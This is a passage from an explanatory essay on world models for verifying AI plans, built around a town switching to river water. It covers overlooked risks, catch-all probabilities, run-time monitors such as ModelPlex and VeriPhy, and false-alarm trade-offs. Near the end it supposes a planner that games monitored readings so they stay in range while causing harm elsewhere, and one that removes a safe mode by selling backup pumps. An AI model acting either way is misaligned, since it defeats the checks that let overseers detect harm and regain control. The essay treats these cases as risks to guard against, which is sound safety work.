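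An accident at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, had already shown how much an omission can matter. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. The reactor's five emergency cooling systems were meant to be independent, but their cables were not kept apart, and the fire damaged all five, according to Slovic and colleagues.

Suppose a model treats five systems as independent, each out of action 1% of the time. In the model, the chance that all five are out together is 1 in 10 billion. If the model omits a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, the true figure is about a million times higher. Checking the 1% figures would not reveal this omission.

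By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts over that time was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. There had been at least three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is fairly weak evidence, because the study examined only two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different.

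The omissions at these plants also differed in kind. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem. At Fukushima, planners had considered tsunamis, but the one that came was far higher than the plant's defences. So a model that includes a variable can still be inadequate if the variable's range stops too low.

Later assessments added fires, floods and shared causes of failure. So people can find and correct omissions, although in this industry they have often done so only after an accident.

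### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book laid the foundations for much of decision theory, contrasted two proverbs. Taken literally, "Look before you leap" means listing every possible state of the world and every course of action, then choosing once and for all. Savage thought this was ridiculous, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means solving a limited problem, which Savage called a small world.

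A small world merges many possibilities into one and treats some situations as final results even though further uncertainty follows from them. For example, the town's model treats "the town drinks river water and has 12 extra infections" as a single result, but it covers both a future in which the pipes release lead and one in which they don't.

A decision made in a small world is sound if describing the possibilities in more detail would not change it. Reviewers can test this by splitting a possibility and recalculating. Splitting the town's result into "with lead pipes" and "without lead pipes" changes the verdict on the plan, so the model is too small for this decision.

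But they can apply the test only to distinctions they think of. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience. A reviewer who relies on this theory can conclude that a plan meets the specification if the description is detailed enough, but can't use the theory to establish that the detail is sufficient.

### Reasoning about possibilities nobody can name

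People can know that they have probably missed something without knowing what. One way to allow for this is a catch-all, a possibility that stands for everything not on the list. If the model covers all the important routes to harm, let the probability of harm be h. If c is the chance that it has missed an important one, and g is the chance of harm in that case, the total is:

P(harm) = (1 − c) × h + c × g

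Suppose the limit on the risk of harm is 1 in 10,000 and the model's estimate, h, is 1 in 50,000. If the chance of an important omission, c, is 1%, and such an omission would cause harm one time in ten, the catch-all adds 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from outside the model. To stay within the limit, c would have to be below about 0.08%. For a strict specification, reviewers may therefore gain very little by making h more accurate.

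Reviewers can sometimes estimate c × g from experience. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills, although engineers typically don't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. This figure covers every cause of failure, including those that nobody listed. A town considering river water could look up how often switching to it caused harm that other towns' plans hadn't mentioned. For a plan with no close precedent, any estimate of c × g is little more than a guess.

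The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have studied how someone's beliefs should change when they become aware of a new possibility. According to one well-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should keep the same relative probabilities. Anyone who thought bacteria twice as likely as a chemical spill should still think so after learning that lead is another possibility. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't always rational, because the new possibility can change what the existing evidence means.

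Suppose tap water turns brown in the oldest streets. Engineers put the chance of a burst main at 60%, because old mains burst more often, and the chance of river mud at 40%. Then someone mentions that the water may be corroding iron pipes. Corrosion would explain the brown water's location at least as well as a burst main does, so most of the probability assigned to corrosion should come from the burst main's 60%.

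Reviewers who find a missing cause should add it to the model and also recheck the links that the builders estimated from data it affected. For instance, if lead caused some of the illness in past records, the builders may have attributed that illness to bacteria.

A catch-all lets reviewers conclude that a plan is too risky, or that the town should choose a reversible one, but it doesn't help them work out where to look for what the model leaves out.

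### Must the model contain every undiscovered flaw?

Some critics of Dalrymple's proposal have asked how it could work for computers. Suppose the specification requires only that a screen correctly show which programs are running. A plan could break this rule by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It seems the world model would have to contain every undiscovered flaw in the machine, which is impossible.

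The reply is that the model only has to mark the actions for which it can't rule out such a flaw, so that the checker can reject them. The proof then has to show only that a particular action is very unlikely to use a flaw, not that the whole system is free of them. That could be feasible if a planner is limited to sending a machine 50 simple commands.

A checker that rejected every doubtful action would not need a complete model. But it might leave very little useful work for an AI system to do, and nobody has shown how much would remain.

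The model also has to be right about which actions are harmless. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can repeatedly read some rows of a memory chip and thereby alter data in neighbouring rows that it never accesses. Before then, a carefully built model might well have classed reading memory as harmless. Formal verification removes many software flaws, but the proofs usually assume that the hardware works as designed.

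In the town's case, the river is more acidic than any water in the model's data, so a model that marked everything outside its data would stop the plan even though nobody had thought of lead. But if the danger came from chloride and the model had no variable for it, the river would look normal and get no mark.

Marks are most reliable for gaps that somebody has already named. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driving agent that queries its world model about what might be in a blind spot. If the answer is uncertain, the agent checks before changing lanes. This works because the builders gave the model a way to represent the blind spot.

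A learned simulator can lose information from its own observations without any sign of the loss. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tested a world model for a simulated car. The researchers used the same probe to look for obstacles in the model's internal state after an observation and in the states it then predicted for the planner. The obstacle information did not carry over to the predicted states, so the planner was choosing among futures that lacked it.

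The planner's warning system used an ensemble, a set of predictors whose disagreement is supposed to indicate uncertainty. The disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, where guessing would score 0.5. This result comes from one model in one simulator, but it shows why reviewers should test a model's warnings on known dangers before relying on them to reveal unknown ones.

### Making a list before seeing the model

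The fault-tree results strengthen the case for asking people to write down what matters before they open the model. They can use the six kinds of omission above as headings, which makes them consider actors and long delays as well as variables.

Past mistakes provide another checklist. Slovic and colleagues collected ways in which experts had overlooked routes to disaster, and four of them suggest questions for the town:

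| What experts overlooked | Their example | Question for the water plan |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works as a whole | A loss of pressure in the DC-10's cargo hold could destroy its controls | Could a change at the treatment plant damage pipes miles away? |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Acid rain from burning coal | What builds up in pipes or in people over ten years? |
| How people respond to safety measures | Levees encourage building on flood plains, so each flood does more damage | Will people stop filtering water once the town calls it safe? |
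| Causes that defeat several safeguards at once | The Browns Ferry fire | Do the backup supplies share a pump or a power line? |

Heuer recommends that analysts name the relevant variables they have no information about, consider what values these might have, and adjust their confidence accordingly. He also suggests they ask whether the lack of information is itself a sign of something unusual. For the town, "nobody knows how many lead pipes there are" is a useful finding, and a modeller who leaves the pipes out because there are no records hides it.

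A team can easily name hundreds of possible dangers that a model leaves out, but discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely than it is. Slovic and colleagues report that leading researchers in recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, regretted publicising its hypothetical risks after public debate led people to treat them as real. Reviewers should rank the items by how much harm they could do and how easy they are to check. Lead pipes, for example, would rank high on both because they can do serious harm and are easy to count.

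### Asking outsiders and the people affected

Flint's residents knew within weeks that something about their water had changed, and General Motors had corroded engine parts to prove it. Neither needed a theory of lead corrosion to provide useful evidence. Ammann wants tools that help people state goals and assumptions when the knowledge is unspoken or spread across several groups, which suits this problem well. Someone still has to invite the people who have that knowledge, such as plumbers, before a tool can collect it.

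People who are good at naming dangers may still rank them poorly. In surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did. Diseases actually killed about 15 times as many. Respondents tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. So reviewers should take local people's lists of dangers seriously but get the probabilities from elsewhere.

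Consultation fails if nobody has to act on the answers. Flint's officials received complaints about the river water but kept using it for another year. A review could require the builders to add each serious suggestion to the model or record why they left it out. It could also let someone independent delay the plan until the builders have done so.

### Comparing models

A second model built from other data can reveal an omission, but agreement between models is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because they may omit the same thing. In *CivWorldBench*, nearly all the language models misjudged the size of effects so badly that they did worse than a forecast of no effect. Ten of them, if asked about the water plan, could produce similar lists that all leave out how residents would react.

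A useful comparison of two models also has to allow for different names and levels of detail. One model may have a single variable for "water quality" where the other has separate variables for bacteria, chloride and lead. A program that matches names will report hundreds of differences, most of them harmless. Reviewers can instead use both models to answer the same practical questions, such as what happens to a child in an old house, and investigate any answers that differ.

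### Tracing failed predictions to missing causes

When a prediction fails although every known link in the model seems right, the model may be missing something. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following its predicted orbit. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be to explain the difference, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's theory explained in 1915 that Mercury's orbit departed from the prediction because Newton's law of gravity was slightly wrong.

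A failed prediction can show that the model is missing something without showing whether it is a variable or a mechanism. Reviewers can narrow it down by looking for a pattern in the errors. If a town has more illness than the model predicted, and the extra cases are mostly in houses built before 1950, they should look at what else those houses have in common. Testing the water in a few old houses and a few new ones would then distinguish lead pipes from other explanations, such as the residents' age.

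Of the four methods, this one is best at finding causes that none of the experts had thought of. But it works only after a prediction has failed, and by then people may be ill. Old records and small trials can reveal some failures in advance, but only if people keep a record of unexplained errors instead of adjusting the model until they disappear. If the town's modellers respond to the extra illness by strengthening the link from bacteria to infection, the model will fit the data again, but the lead will go unnoticed and the children will keep drinking it.

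## Cautious models and checks while the plan runs

Some questions will still be open when a review ends. The town's reviewers may not know how quickly the treatment plant's staff will adjust the chemicals when the river floods, and they may have missed something else. When reviewers know a question is unsettled, the model can include every answer they find believable. To catch mistakes that nobody has noticed, people can compare events with the model's predictions while the plan runs, and stop the plan if they don't match.

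### A range instead of one probability

Suppose the river floods five times a year, and 30 people fall ill whenever the staff adjust the chemicals too late. If p is the chance that they are late, the plan causes 150p cases a year on average. The safety specification allows 20, so the plan is acceptable if p is at most 13.3%.

The builders put p at 5%, which gives 7.5 cases. The reviewers think p could be anywhere from 2% to 20% and have no good reason to prefer one figure. A cautious model keeps the whole range, and a plan passes only if it is acceptable at every value in that range.

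| Plan | Cases a year if p is 2% | Cases a year if p is 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take river water all year | 3 | 30 | Reject |
| Use stored water on the first day of each flood, so a late response makes only 10 people ill | 1 | 10 | Accept |

At the midpoint of the range, 11%, there would have been 16.5 cases, and the original plan would have been approved. With the full range, the planner has to find a plan that is safe even if the staff are often late.

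Economists call uncertainty Knightian when people can't put a single probability on something. The town can estimate how likely a flood is from its good records of the river, but it has no records of how the staff respond, so that uncertainty is Knightian. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both kinds of uncertainty in one framework, and Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps that aim.

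Caution makes plans harder to approve, though. If the reviewers let p range from 0 to 100% because they could not rule out any value, even the plan with stored water could cause 50 cases and would fail. Ranges also compound. If the predicted harm is the product of ten quantities, each of which could be 1.5 times its middle estimate, the worst case is about 58 times the middle estimate.

If the range of possible outcomes is wide enough, doing nothing fails the specification as well. Suppose the specification limited all illness from tap water to 40 cases a year. Water from the lake causes 30 cases now, but if nobody can rule out a bloom of toxic algae that makes 500 people ill, continuing to use the lake also fails, and the town has no permitted source of water.

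Dalrymple's example of a specification avoids this by counting only people who would have been unharmed if the AI controller had done nothing. A controller that does nothing therefore always meets the specification, even if the lake is drying up.

That specification also compares the two futures under the same assumptions about the unknowns, which can keep a good plan from being rejected. Suppose the town has between 500 and 1,500 residents with weak immune systems, and that each year lake water makes 2% of them ill and river water 3%. The lake then causes 10 to 30 cases and the river 15 to 45. The number of these residents is the same in both futures, so the river adds 1% of it, or 5 to 15 cases. That is under the limit of 20, so the plan should pass. Subtracting the lake's best case from the river's worst would instead give 35 extra cases, and the plan would fail.

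### Over-approximation and sound abstraction

A model over-approximates the world if it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for such models wherever feasible, because a plan that is safe in every course of events the model includes is also safe in the real one. The haulage firm's bridge rule fails this requirement because it leaves out the possibility that a convoy breaks the bridge.

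A sound abstraction is a simplified model that over-approximates a more detailed one. For example, the town might replace the exact acidity of its water with two coarse states: "mild" for a pH of 7.5 or above, and "corrosive" for anything lower. If the real pH can fall from 7.6 to 7.4 in an hour, the simplified model must allow "mild" to become "corrosive" in an hour. In general, whenever the detailed system can go from state x to state x′, the simplified model must allow a step from any coarse state that describes x to one that describes x′. (The formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use also covers probabilities.)

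In such a model, allowing an impossible change is a less serious mistake than excluding a real one. If the model allows corrosive water to become mild in a minute, which no treatment could achieve, it is still sound, though the extra possibility may rule out some good plans. But if it excludes a change that really happens, a proof based on it may be worthless.

This makes the reviewers' job clearer because they don't have to decide how likely each change is, and they can refute the model with one real event that it rules out. But they can prove that an abstraction is sound only by comparing it with a more detailed model, which someone also has to check.

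### Modelling people without predicting them

The same approach could make people much easier to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the plan against every one.

If river water tastes bad, for example, households might keep drinking it, boil it, buy bottled water or use their garden wells. It would be very hard to predict how many would do each. A cautious model lists all four options and lets any number of households choose any of them. Reviewers only have to ask whether people might do anything else. If the wells contain dangerous bacteria, the plan fails unless the town closes or treats them, and nobody has to forecast how many households would use them.

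It is hard to decide which behaviours to leave out of the set. A pedestrian could jump in front of a car at any moment, and a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could hardly drive at all. So somebody has to judge which behaviours are believable, and that judgement can be wrong. The problem of omissions also remains, because the set gives no protection against behaviours that its builders never thought of.

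### How a run-time monitor works

In an online discussion of the framework, a reader asked how useful a guarantee is if the real world differs from the world model. The reader preferred the kind of guarantee used in learning theory, which holds for any data as long as the training and test data come from the same source. One of the framework's authors replied that this condition is itself a very simple world model. The author also suggested monitoring the system's surroundings for signs that the model is inaccurate and, if any appear, switching the system to a safe mode in which people can disable it.

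The suggestion is sensible, because the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound gives no credit for noticing a departure and stopping. In the town, a run-time monitor could work like this:

1. Before the switch, use the model to calculate a range for everything the town will measure. Suppose it predicts that weekly tests in 20 old houses will find an average of 1 to 5 micrograms of lead per litre of water.
2. Choose a response to a reading outside the range, such as going back to the lake, and make sure the lake pumps still work.
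3. Once the plan starts, take the measurements on schedule and compare them with the predictions.
4. If a reading is outside the range, carry out the response immediately and investigate afterwards.
5. Don't restart the plan until someone has explained the mismatch and corrected the model.

A harmless reading can still be a good reason to stop if it shows that the model is wrong, because the proof may then no longer apply. This includes surprisingly low readings.

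Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions its model assumes. If it isn't, a backup system takes over, with a shorter list of safety rules and a model that assumes less about the road. Ammann's thesis proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup controller together. This matters because the handover between them can fail even when each works well alone.

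### ModelPlex and the water tank

Choosing what to check is the hard part. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for doing this in systems where a computer controls a physical process. Its running example is a tank that must not overflow. The controller can add or drain up to 1 litre per second, and it decides again at least every ε seconds. If the tank has a capacity of m litres and now contains x litres, the inflow must be at most (m − x)/ε litres per second to prevent an overflow before the next decision.

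Waiting for the water to pass the top would be useless, since the harm would already have happened. ModelPlex uses three monitors instead. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller decides every 2 seconds:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | The inflow is no more than 0.5 litres per second |
| Model monitor | At the next reading | The level has changed by the flow multiplied by the time, within a small tolerance |
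| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | The tank would stay within its limit even if the real flow differed a little from the command |

If the real inflow can exceed the command by 0.05 litres per second, the prediction monitor allows a command of only 0.45. If any check fails, a fail-safe action replaces the command. The tolerance is necessary because no sensor or valve is exact, and without it the monitors would trigger the fail-safe action far too often.

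Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every observed step passes the model monitor, the level is still safe at the latest reading. A program derives the monitors from the verified model, so engineers don't have to guess which conditions matter.

In a simulation, the controller gave an unsafe command after 4 seconds, and the controller monitor caught it before it took effect. An unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, at 14 seconds. Both times, the fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed the extra inflow.

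The guarantee about what happens next requires a limit on how far reality can depart from the model between readings. If a burst pipe added 2 litres per second, a drain that removes 1 litre per second could not stop the water from rising. The method's other test cases were also small. The largest, a train controller, had 16 variables and other symbols, while the town's model has 1,000 variables, many of which follow no known equation.

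In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) put monitors of this kind on a real robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The robot decided what to do about every 0.22 seconds, so it could travel 5.5 centimetres between decisions. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, the monitor overrode it and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short. In simulation, the monitor also detected obstacles that moved maliciously, but Bohrer and colleagues describe the fallback in that case as only a best effort, since a moving obstacle can still hit a stopped robot.

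### False alarms and delay

A monitor that reacts to small differences will often stop a good plan, while one that waits for large differences may react too late. Suppose the town's model predicts that weekly lead readings will be normally distributed, with a mean of 3 micrograms per litre and a standard deviation of 1. Then the pipes start to corrode, and the mean rises to 5.

| Stop if the reading is above | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
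|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 5 | 44 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 6 | 14 years | 6.3 weeks |
| 7 | 600 years | 44 weeks |

With a threshold of 5, the town would make roughly one unnecessary switch a year. A threshold of 6 would nearly eliminate unnecessary switches, but people would drink the contaminated water for about a month longer.

Better measurements reduce both problems. If the town tested 80 houses instead of 20, and their readings varied independently, the standard deviation would halve. A threshold of 4.5 would then give a false alarm only once in 14 years and detect the rise in 1.2 weeks on average.

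Large models make the trade-off worse. If the town monitored 1,000 independent quantities, each with a threshold three standard deviations above its average, it would have more than one false alarm a week. To reduce that to one a year, it would have to raise the thresholds to about 4.1 standard deviations, and a rise of two standard deviations in one quantity would then take over a year to detect. People will therefore have to choose a fairly short list of things to monitor closely, so they will again have to decide which parts of the model matter.

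### Whether a learned model can guard itself

A monitor can also check the planner's proposed actions by simulating them in the world model before they happen. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that such a monitor depends on the model being right. If the haulage firm's simulator treats a convoy as a single lorry, a monitor that uses the same simulator will approve the convoy.

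Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that nobody can give strong assurance that a learned model is accurate. In the engineering tradition they favour, the people who approve a critical system must understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. Training a network on examples doesn't provide that understanding, and tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which it will operate. They also see merit in the opposing view that analysis and testing can provide some assurance.

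Their alternative is a guard with its own, much simpler model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a radar and the physics of how a car slows down. Engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on motorways below a certain speed. But it may brake when there is no danger or cause a collision from behind, and it does nothing about other hazards.

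Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a layer between the main system and the emergency braking system. Suppose a car's main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A third system, with a different learned model, might detect an unknown obstacle earlier and change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this middle system is safe, because it is only meant to make emergency braking rarer. It helps most if its mistakes differ from the main system's, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

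This argument seems right about guards, and it applies to explicit models too. The town could fit a valve that closes the river intake whenever a sensor detects that the water is too acidic. The valve would work even if the world model contained nothing about lead, though somebody would have to know that acidity matters. A plan that affects an economy has no equally simple guard, because no single sensor can measure whether the plan is safe.

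### Assumptions that have to stay true

Reviewers approve a model for certain conditions, and those conditions can change after the plan starts. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a system must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold and work out what any change means for safety. If fog comes down, for example, a self-driving car has to detect the fog and determine whether it can still drive safely with less reliable sensors.

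According to Zou, a model that has only learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility can't settle this. Zou also warns that the simulator, the monitor and the written safety case may each define acceptable risk differently. For example, a monitor might accept any pH above 6.5 when the proof assumed at least 7. The article announces a type of model meant to keep such assumptions consistent but presents no results, so it is better evidence that such a model is needed than that this one works.

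Monitoring assumptions also gives earlier warnings than monitoring outcomes:

| What the town monitors | When a warning might come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity of the treated water | Within hours | Useful only if someone knows that it matters |
| Lead in tap water | Within weeks | Homes the town doesn't test may be worse |
| Lead in children's blood | After months | The children have already swallowed the lead |

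The builders' list of what they deliberately left out of the model is a good source of assumptions to monitor, since each entry already includes the condition that the omission depends on.

### When a monitor can't help

A monitor can prevent a harm only if detecting the problem and responding to it take less time than the harm takes to occur. The robot needs a fraction of a second to do both. The town might need six weeks to detect the lead and two days to switch back to the lake, and some children would drink contaminated water during that time. Switching back also wouldn't immediately restore the protective coating inside the pipes.

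Some actions can't be undone. If a plan releases a new species of fish into the river, a monitor may detect a year later that the fish are spreading, but by then nobody can remove them. Carrying out a plan in stages helps with harms that build up slowly, because the town can try river water on one street before extending it to others. Staging doesn't help much when even a small first step is irreversible, so reviewers should demand much stronger evidence before approving such a step.

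A monitor can also detect changes only in what somebody measures. If the model leaves out lead, the town may never test for it. Watching general signs of trouble that don't come from the model would help, such as complaints about the water's colour and taste, which in Flint began within weeks. Measurements can miss things too. The distance sensor on Bohrer and colleagues' robot detected only about 94% of obstacles, and their proof assumes that the readings are correct.

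This problem gets worse if the planner can predict what people will measure. A search for plans that keep every reading in range may find some that do harm elsewhere, like the SmartVault plans that fooled the camera. The town could make such plans harder to find by randomly choosing which houses to test after the planner has chosen the plan.

Switching to a safe mode works only if one is available. An aeroplane in flight, for example, can't stop the way a car usually can. A planner told to cut costs might also remove the town's safe mode by selling the lake pumps, because the model predicts that the town will never need them again. The safety specification should therefore require every plan to keep its safe mode available until people agree to give it up. If the lake runs dry in the meantime, even working pumps won't help, and the town will have no safe water to switch to when there is an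 alarm about the river.
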